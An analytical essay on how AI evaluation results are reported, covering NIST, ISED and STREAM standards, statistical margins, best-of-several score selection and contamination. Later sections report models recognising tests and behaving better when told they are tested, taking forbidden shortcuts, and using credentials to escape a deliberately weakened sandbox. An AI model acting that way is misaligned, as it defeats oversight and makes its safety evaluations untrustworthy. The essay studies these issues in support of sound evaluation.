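The draft also lets anyone write a profile, which adapts the template to a particular use. A profile can make an optional field required but can never loosen a requirement. A group of hospitals, for example, could write a profile that requires confidence intervals and outside testing, and buy only models whose documentation conforms to it. A certification scheme can also turn a profile's recommendations into requirements. A company that claims conformity must state whether it means the basic template or a named profile, so a reader can start by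 checking which one it names.

The draft covers models but not whole systems. NIST defines a model as its architecture and parameters, roughly its design and the numbers it learned in training. Search tools and filters that block dangerous answers are part of the surrounding system. Amironesei and Dunietz say they left systems out because practices for documenting them are less mature, and because they have found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components but not others. They have asked reviewers for suggestions, and say that much of the guidance would work for systems with some adaptation.

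This limit matters for test results because people normally use a model as part of a system. If our developer tested its model with a search tool, the 83% is the score for the model and the tool together. A customer who buys the model alone may get a lower score. Similarly, the customer can learn little about how the model behaves without a filter from a refusal rate measured with the filter on.

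### Five things every report should state

ISED's advice applies to any evaluator, including developers, government institutes and independent researchers. It proposes a minimum of five items, with detail in proportion to the system's risk.

1. **Intent.** The evaluator says why it ran the test and which uses the result applies to, such as typical use or deliberate misuse.
2. **Methodology.** The evaluator explains what it measured, how, and why the method suits the purpose. If an AI model marked the answers, the report should give that model's version and instructions, and say how far people checked its marks. It should also describe the questions, including their language and date. A question about who is prime minister of Canada, for instance, has a correct answer that changes.
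3. **Specifications.** The report identifies the version of the model and the settings, in enough detail for others to repeat the test or relate it to their own use.
4. **Caveats and limitations.** ISED wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. It also wants evaluators to say when a benchmark has become saturated, meaning that all the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them.
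5. **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator discloses its relationship with the company whose model it tested.

The fifth item, conflicts of interest, is rare in the other documents. A developer that tests its own model can easily disclose the conflict because it is obvious. Disclosure is more informative when an outside firm does the testing, since the reader may not know that the developer paid for the work or could choose whether to publish it. Oddly, the five key takeaways at the top of ISED's post include advice on withholding sensitive details but omit conflicts of interest.

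The AAIMES Network's guide is for third-party testers who run existing benchmarks. It follows the first two stages of AI 800-2 closely, but leaves out the interpretation of results, red-teaming, uplift studies and most issues specific to testing agents. Its advice is mainly about what to record. For each benchmark, testers should note what it is said to measure and how well supported that claim is. If an AI model marks the answers, they should compare its marks with human judgments on a representative sample.

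The Network also asks testers to document every round of adjustments to a test, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the result. It says these records allow others to judge whether the final test was fair. Suppose our developer tried six prompts, which scored 71%, 74%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 83%. From the full sequence, readers could learn that the model is sensitive to wording and that ordinary users may get something closer to 71%, which they couldn't learn from the final score alone.

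### What evaluators should withhold

ISED presumes openness, with exceptions for three kinds of material. The first is test data that is dangerous in itself, such as correct answers to questions about making chemical weapons. ISED would share this data only with vetted recipients who need it. The public would get a description of how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, some information about its contents and possibly synthetic examples.

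The second is what evaluators learn by attacking a model, such as a successful jailbreak (a technique for getting past its safeguards). ISED recommends sending the details securely to the developer, which can repair the weakness, or to bodies such as the government institutes in the AAIMES Network. A public report should describe the setup without giving enough detail for anyone to infer the technique.

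The third is test questions that could leak into training data. Some evaluators add a "canary string" to published tests, a distinctive piece of text that makes the tests easier to detect in training data. ISED doubts that this is enough, and points out that developers can also use released questions to generate similar ones for training. It therefore advises withholding a large share of the questions, though evaluators still disagree about how much. Comparing scores on the public and private questions can also help reveal such training. If our model scored 83% on 100 published questions and 60% on 100 private ones of the same difficulty, its developer had probably trained it on the published set or something like it.

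Testers who keep their questions secret cannot easily follow NIST's suggestion to release transcripts, because transcripts normally contain the questions. One compromise is to publish the result for each question, identified only by a number, and share the transcripts only with a trusted institute. Readers can then compare models question by question but cannot judge the quality of the questions.

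*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a developer give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in its report. This partly helps readers who cannot tell why a company withheld something. They still cannot see the details, but they no longer have to take the developer's word for them.

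### STREAM: a checklist for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin and colleagues, from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute GovAI and Stanford University, published the first version of STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. They chose that area partly because experts seemed to agree more about which capabilities would be dangerous there than in many others, and they think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

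The checklist has 28 questions in six categories. Some are alternatives, so an evaluator who used human graders skips the questions about AI graders.

| Category | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which threat the test relates to, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and an example question with a response |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, how the testers made the marking criteria, who or what marked the answers, and whether anyone compared markers |
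| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were active, and how the testers drew out the model's best performance |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How people did on the test and who they were, or why a human comparison was unsuitable and what the testers used instead |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, expected near-term progress, the time allowed for review before release, and notable disagreements |

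Several of these questions go further than anything in the NIST drafts or ISED's advice. For example, STREAM asks which results would rule a capability in or out. A developer might say before testing that a score under 50% would show its model cannot give serious help to a would-be weapons maker. If the model then scores 83%, the developer can't easily call the result reassuring, as it could if it had never named a threshold. STREAM also asks whether the developer preregistered the conditions that would disprove its conclusion, since a developer could otherwise choose them after seeing the score.

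The questions about active safeguards and human performance both help readers interpret a score. A model may do badly on a weapons benchmark because it refuses to answer, in which case the score measures its safeguards. If someone later gets past them, the model may prove far more capable than the report suggested. Human scores give a point of comparison, since a model that scores 83% outperforms specialists who score 40% on the same questions but not specialists who score 95%.

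McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to describe changes to published tests. Their example is ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory procedures. For the version in its o3 model report, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The changes may well have improved the test, but they also made it a different test, so its scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the original.

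Outsiders can use the *STREAM* checklist to score a model report. Reports earn credit for what they disclose, even if the method they describe is weak. For example, one item is about whether anyone compared the AI marker with human markers. A developer that reports making no comparison has answered it, but one that made a careful comparison and didn't mention it has not. A high score therefore shows that readers have enough information to judge the test, which may still be poor. *STREAM* includes model answers for each item and a three-page template for developers to fill in. These should help report writers, who often work to tight release schedules. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

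Other researchers have proposed their own formats. Audit Cards record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the testers' resources and access. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would add a layer to help people interpret reported results.

### Uplift studies

Benchmark standards fit human uplift studies badly, because an uplift study measures people using a model. When NIST released its benchmark guidelines, AI 800-2, it said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. It published a draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is the new federal term for AI) gives 22 February as the deadline for comments, so the final text will not be out soon.

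As Paskov and colleagues note, people increasingly use uplift studies to inform decisions about releasing and governing AI models, so a poorly reported study could do real damage. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, medicine's decades-old reporting standard for randomised trials, as a precedent for STREAM, and they include preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* borrows more directly from other fields. It starts from four kinds of validity that social scientists use to judge an experiment: whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the treatment caused the effect, whether the study measured what it claims to, and whether the result holds elsewhere. It then adds a fifth principle, on transparency, repeatability and verification.

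The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows why a report should include the statistics. Participants finished the core tasks at nearly equal rates with and without AI, which a developer could summarise as "no uplift". But by a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. Only 6.6% of the group without AI finished, so a six-point gain would nearly double the rate. The trial was too small to rule out such a gain, and a reader needs the group sizes and the interval to see that.

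### Where the documents agree

The table compares the four documents most directly relevant to publishing the results of a benchmark or similar test and the details behind them. "Yes" means that the document asks for the information, and a dash means that it has no item or practice devoted to that information. I left out the AAIMES Network's guide, which is mostly about records, and NIST's draft on uplift studies.

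| Item | AI 800-2 (draft) | AI 300-1 (draft, default profile) | ISED | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Yes | Recommended | Yes | Yes |
| Identity of the model | Settings | Required | Yes | Yes, with exact version |
| How the testers marked answers | Yes, as a setting | Recommended | Yes | Yes |
| Margin of error | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on what the result means | Yes | Recommended in some cases | Yes | Yes, as conditions that would disprove the conclusion |
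| Comparison with people | — | — | — | Yes, or a reason for leaving it out |
| Results by group of people | — | Optional | — | — |
| Tester's ties to the developer | — | Optional | Yes | — |
| Outside check of the results | — | Optional | — | Only for withheld details |
| List of every test the developer ran | — | — | — | — |

The standards are largely alike in how they ask evaluators to describe a single test. They differ more on comparisons with people and on who did the testing, and none of them requires a developer to say what else it ran. STREAM's question about preregistration and the AAIMES Network's advice to keep records of abandoned configurations come closest, but a tester can follow that advice without publishing the records. If our developer ran seven science tests and published only the one on which its model scored 83%, it could supply all five of ISED's items for that test,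 with an accurate margin of error and a frank account of its limitations, and never mention the other six.

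## What can a reader learn from a well-reported evaluation, and what not?

Suppose our developer follows the reporting standards and publishes the 83% along with the number of questions, the prompt, the marking method, the number of attempts and the exact version of the model. A reader can then check how much of the score could be luck, and so catch several common mistakes. Other weaknesses remain even when the report is complete and honest, because they lie in the test or the model and the developer may not know about them.

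### The margin around 83%

The range that ISED gives for this score, 74% to 89%, takes only a few lines to derive. Treat the 100 questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and let *p* be the share of the pool that the model would get right. Scores on 100-question tests then scatter around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). The 95% interval contains every value of *p* that puts the observed score within 1.96 standard errors:

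|0.83 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100)

Solving this gives limits of 74.5% and 89.1%. If the true rate were 74.5%, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and a score of 83% would be about 8.5 points too high, which is about the largest gap we would put down to chance. The upper limit is closer to 83% than the lower one because scores vary less as the true rate approaches 100%. Using 83% in the standard error formula is quicker and gives 76% to 90%, which is close enough for most purposes.

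A reader needs only the disclosed score and number of questions to calculate the margin of error. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 2.3 points either way. Testers often skip this calculation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

The interval accounts only for chance. Suppose the test required written answers, and an AI marker accepted 30% of the wrong ones and rejected 2% of the right ones. A model that answered 78 of 100 questions correctly would then receive about 83 marks (0.98 × 78 + 0.30 × 22 ≈ 83). A longer test would narrow the interval but would not reduce this five-point error. For readers to see the error, the developer would have to publish a comparison between the AI marker and human markers.

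### A rival at 87%

A competitor now announces 87% on a test of the same length. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

√(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) ≈ 0.050

The gap is four points and its standard error is five. If the two models were equally good, a gap of at least four points in either direction would appear nearly half the time. Each model would have to answer about 610 questions for a four-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

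ISED points to the overlap between the two intervals, which is a reasonable warning sign but a crude test. A rival scoring 93% would have an interval of 86% to 97%, which still overlaps with ours, but the ten-point gap would be 2.2 standard errors, so chance would be a poor explanation for it.

Margins of error on both scores would have shown the problem with the 87% claim. Results for each question would help if both models took the same test, but even if the rival correctly answered every question our model did plus four more, that would be weak evidence of a real difference. If the models were equally good, one would get all four of those questions right and the other would miss them all one time in eight.

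### Publishing the best of five

Now suppose the developer tested five versions of its model, all with a true rate of 83%, and published the highest score. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 3.8 points, the expected gain is 1.16 × 3.8, or about 4 points. The developer would typically announce 87%, matching its rival without improving the model.

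| Versions tested, all equally good | Expected gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2 points |
| 5 | 4 points |
| 10 | 6 points |
| 20 | 7 points |

These figures assume that each version's errors are independent. If all five versions answer the same 100 questions, an unusually easy or hard set shifts all their scores in the same direction. With the question mix from the previous section, in which the model had a 50% chance of getting each of 26 questions right, the gain from five versions falls to about 3 points.

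A margin of error doesn't correct the bias from testing several versions and publishing the best score. The developer could report 87% with a correctly calculated interval of 79% to 92%, and readers would still take 87% as the best guess. Readers could see the problem if the developer disclosed how many versions it tested and the score of each, but none of the reporting standards requires this. Releasing the version that did best is fine, as long as the published score comes from a new run on fresh questions.

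Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asking which is better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they tested only two pairs of models. The result for the identical copies is still hard to dispute, since any difference between them has to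 be noise. The researchers want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions.

### NIST AI 800-3 and the two meanings of accuracy

The previous section gave a narrow and a wide margin for the 83%. In February 2026, NIST published a report on the distinction behind them, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. They call performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy*, and performance on all the similar questions a tester might have asked *generalised accuracy*.

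The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can change the conclusion. Suppose our model and its rival each answer the 100 questions five times, averaging 83% and 87%, and the rival's answers vary about as much as our model's. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the rival is very probably better at this test. For generalised accuracy, it is about 4.2 points if the questions one model finds hard are unrelated to those the other finds hard, so the lead could again easily be due to chance. Keller and colleagues found pairs of real models in this position.

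One study ran 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). It compared three ways of calculating accuracy and its uncertainty. The common method divides the spread of results by the square root of the number of questions. The second averages repeated attempts at each question. The third fits a generalised linear mixed model, which is standard in other fields but which few AI evaluators use.

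In its simplest form, such a model gives each AI system a capability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer equal capability minus difficulty. A system with an 83% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty has log-odds of about 1.6 on that question. On a question one unit harder, its log-odds fall to 0.6, or a 64% chance.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, compares three methods that produced similar scores but different margins of error. It shows that the common method makes the margin for benchmark accuracy too wide. The common method's margin for generalised accuracy is valid, but repeated attempts narrow it and the mixed model narrows it further. The added precision requires extra assumptions, for example about how question difficulty varies. Testers can check some of these against the data, but a reader who sees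 a mixed-model margin needs to know what the tester assumed.

The mixed model also separates how much questions vary in difficulty from how much results vary on the same question, which a single score combines. A group of the tested systems averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. Some of the table problems were much harder for the systems than others, while the logic problems were more even in difficulty. The systems' results on any one question were more consistent for the table problems than for the logic problems.

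### What an average hides about agents

These patterns matter most for agents, AI systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers argued that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks on each run. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but it doesn't know which task the second will fail next.

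They measure this with a formula set out in the paper behind their comment, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The tester averages over the tasks. Three models with the same 83% can look like this:

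| Chance of success on each of 100 questions | Average score | Consistency | Questions right five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 certain, 17 hopeless | 83% | 1.00 | 83 |
| 70 certain, 26 even, 4 hopeless | 83% | 0.74 | about 71 |
| 83% on every question | 83% | 0.44 | about 39 |

If a developer ran each question only once, neither the developer nor its readers could tell which row its model belonged to. Repeated runs with per-question results would show which row was right.

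Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The others are robustness to small changes, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety, which they define narrowly as how often an agent breaks the rules and how bad the consequences are. Agents often handled real faults, such as a tool timing out, but failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. Most agents' confidence did not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

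Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole course of an agent's actions as well as the final result.

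The paper covers only 15 models and two benchmarks, and the comment describes models released up to late 2025, so newer models may do better. Errors in the tests also distort reliability measures. One benchmark's answer key contained errors, so agents that confidently gave the right answer appeared overconfident. When the researchers removed those tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent.

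### Does the test measure what matters?

A developer can report everything it knows and still leave the reader in doubt. The most general problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Our 100 exam questions are a proxy for the ability to help research chemists, and adding more would not show how good a proxy they are.

The question writers for GPQA-Diamond, a respected benchmark, labelled each question by difficulty. Keller and colleagues found that these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. NIST suggests that different things may be difficult for people and models, or that the labels may be wrong for people too. Either way, a model that answers "expert" questions may not have an expert's command of the subject.

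*Why Machines Will Still Not Rule the World* (2026) argues that leaderboards based on users' preferences measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, rather than performance in long and consequential tasks. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence it cites, which is about companies tuning models to the leaderboard. In one of the cited experiments, Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks showed limited benefit. A reader who saw only the Arena-style score could not have known that the benefit elsewhere was limited.

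### Weak elicitation

The AAIMES Network recommends experimenting with elicitation when designing a test. A good report describes these experiments, but it can cover only what the testers tried. A better prompt or tool discovered after publication can make the reported score an underestimate of what the model can do.

For example, in Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, teams used the model to work on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the model's system card. Graders gave no team more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

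The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to the product and its tools rather than to the model's ability. Better software might therefore have raised the scores. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these problems, but readers can't tell how much higher the scores might have been.

A single success under weak elicitation is enough for a developer to show that its model can do something, but a conclusion that the model cannot do something dangerous depends on the testers having tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

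### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, usually raises a score. If our model would get 70% on questions it had never seen, but had memorised the answers to 43 of the 100, it would score 43 + 0.70 × 57, or about 83. Developers can search their training data for exact copies of the test questions, but this will miss paraphrases, translations and new questions generated from the old ones.

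The score on a private set of questions can serve as a control, as discussed in the previous section. ISED thinks impartial third parties are well suited to keeping such a set. NIST began a programme of tests on hidden data in July 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

However, a small private control set will miss a good deal of contamination. If our developer has 100 public and 100 private questions of equal difficulty, and the model scores 83% on the public set, its private score would have to fall to about 71% for the gap to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Contamination that added ten points could easily go unnoticed. The report should therefore give the size of the private set as well as the score on it.

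### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation of behaviour assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

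Anthropic also looked for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might treat a dangerous-looking action as harmless because nothing seems real.

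A little outside evidence suggests that some models behave better when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it did in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence at the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the rate to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested the sentence in a single environment and called the results very tentative. If they hold up, a published rate of bad behaviour depends on how many of the tests the model recognised as tests. A model that behaved like Fable 5.2 and recognised half its tests would show a rate of about 20%, while its rate in situations it took to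 be real would be 34%.

A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't explain every good result. Anthropic placed several models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Most tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same internal recognition score, so test recognition alone can't account for the difference between them. It may account for some of the improvement in Mythos 5.2, but we can't tell how much from the escape rate alone. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and outside testing, which depend less heavily on the model being fooled.

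### The tested model and the model in use

A report can identify the tested version exactly and still describe something other than what customers get. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). Because the safeguards block most biology research tasks, a biologist who chose Fable based on the Mythos scores might get many of their answers from Opus 5.

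The mix also changes from version to version. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. To know what a typical user receives, a reader would need results from tests run with the safeguards and substitute models in place.

The tested version can also be stronger than the released one. METR reported that the early version of Mythos 5.2 it evaluated did better on AI research tasks than the model Anthropic released. Anthropic says it limited gains in some of those abilities during training. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

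Model reports usually accompany a release, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff may never get one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal systems, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. The system card includes a capability score for an unnamed internal model, which Mowshowitz takes to be Model 4, but a single score provides far less information than a model report.

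Leaving out internal models can change the apparent trend in AI progress. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but the internal models rule that out.

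Outside assessors can fill part of the gap, within limits set by the company. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Its later survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results only for public models. The survey's full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

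### From a score to a decision

Suppose our developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 80% on the science test. Its model scored 83%, with an interval of 74% to 89%. Whether the promise applies depends on a rule that the score does not contain:

- If the developer goes by the score itself, the safeguards apply from 80% upwards.
- If it wants to be confident that the model is over the line, the whole interval must lie above 80%, which takes a score of 88%.
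- If it wants to be confident that the model is under the line, any score from 73% upwards triggers the safeguards.

Our model would trigger them under the first and last rules but not under the middle one. STREAM's question about which results would rule a capability in or out partly fixes this, but developers also need to say how they will treat the margin.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 led to a dispute of this kind. One of Anthropic's safety thresholds concerns AI use doubling the speed of the company's own research, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached it. It estimated that its capability index was growing at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits gave a ratio of 2 or more. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not confidently deny having crossed the threshold.

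His conclusion is reasonable if the burden of proof is on the company, but the index measures how fast the models improved, whatever the cause, while the threshold is about the speed-up from using AI. METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz also objects that the system card does not make clear what higher score would have triggered the next threshold for biological threats.

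METR and Anthropic interpreted similar evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the models of mid-July, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data, so the disagreement did not come from a lack of disclosure.

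Developers also rely on judgement where no threshold applies. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the research threshold after all. Its policy applies the threshold where the company "observes or expects" enough acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

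## What do published evaluation reports contain and omit?

Several research groups have compared published evaluation reports with a checklist, marking each item as present, partly present or missing. Some read a few long system cards closely, while one project ran a program over about 100,000 scores. The groups broadly agree that developers usually publish what they tested and the score but often omit the settings needed to repeat the test. Reports also rarely explain the terms on which the testers worked.

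### Three model reports against the STREAM checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, is the closest reading of such reports. Published in October 2025, it compares that spring's reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM. The standard came out after the reports, so the comparison is a baseline and does not show that the companies fell short of a standard they had agreed to.

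For each benchmark in a report, the reviewers marked each STREAM criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. To earn partial credit, a report had to contain everything the standard lists as the minimum. Two reviewers usually marked each benchmark separately, but only one initially marked the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their marks to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

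Together, the three reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria and fully satisfied eight, but no single test was documented that well. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biorisk questions. Anthropic's best-documented test at least partly satisfied 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures, but they reported the results differently. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. A reader needs both to judge whether a model beats human experts by more than chance.

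The reviewers found seven criteria that none of the reports met. The most notable of these called for an example question, a full description of the elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. These omissions matter most when a company says that its model is not dangerous.

Three cases show how an omission can mislead:

- **o3 and the virology test.** OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. It had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format where they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended one only afterwards, so nobody was hiding anything. But readers had no warning that the easier format might not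 separate the two models.
- **Gemini without the experts.** Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the reviewers added expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison flatters Gemini on the virology test, where the experts had taken the harder version.
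- **Claude's private questions.** Anthropic described a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" without giving an example. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

The reviewers recommend that companies copy one another's best practices and use STREAM as a checklist. A company could publish one example question with the pathogen's name removed, which would reveal little and do little to contaminate future training data. It could give sensitive elicitation details to an independent party, which would then state publicly whether the testers had followed good practice. It could also publish in advance an example of a set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk. At the time, Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not say how it would combine them into an overall judgement.

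The sample is small and probably makes the industry look more open than it is. The reviewers chose companies that were already among the most open about these tests, and some others had published no report for their flagship model or too little to compare. The reviewers also left out red-teaming and human uplift studies, which STREAM does not cover.

### Who did the testing, and on what terms

STREAM deals mainly with the test itself, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances around it. *Audit Cards* draws on 25 earlier papers to identify six kinds of context that a report should contain, then scores 20 reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on them. Developers wrote 13 of the reports, and outside testers such as METR and the UK and US government institutes wrote seven. A report scored 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and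 2 for a comprehensive one.

| Kind of context | What the reader should learn | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and goal of the test, and when its results will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the testers could reach in the model, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
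| Integrity | How someone chose the testers, and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the method, and how to request a correction | 1.10 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about evaluators' access to the model, which makes reassuring findings hard to interpret. A team that had three days with a model with its safety filters on and a team that had a month with the filters off could both truthfully report finding no dangerous capability.

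Integrity scored lowest. Three reports earned a point for it, two from Google and one from Cohere, and even those mostly described the contracts of people who supplied human comparison scores, not of the testing team. None of the seven outside reports earned anything, although readers most need to know who chose and paid the testers when the testers are outsiders. Overall, the outside reports were only slightly more informative than the developers' own, averaging just under 1.0 across all items compared with about 0.8.

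The score for review is too high because it also counts features such as a summary for non-experts and clear definitions. Only four of the 20 reports stated whether anyone had checked their quality before publication. No report said when its findings would stop applying, such as after further training of the model.

Reports from the same company varied a good deal, so a reader who knows only that a company publishes evaluations doesn't know how much to expect. The averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 for a model card for Gemma 2, one of the company's smaller models, to 1.44 for a long technical paper on Gemini 1.5.

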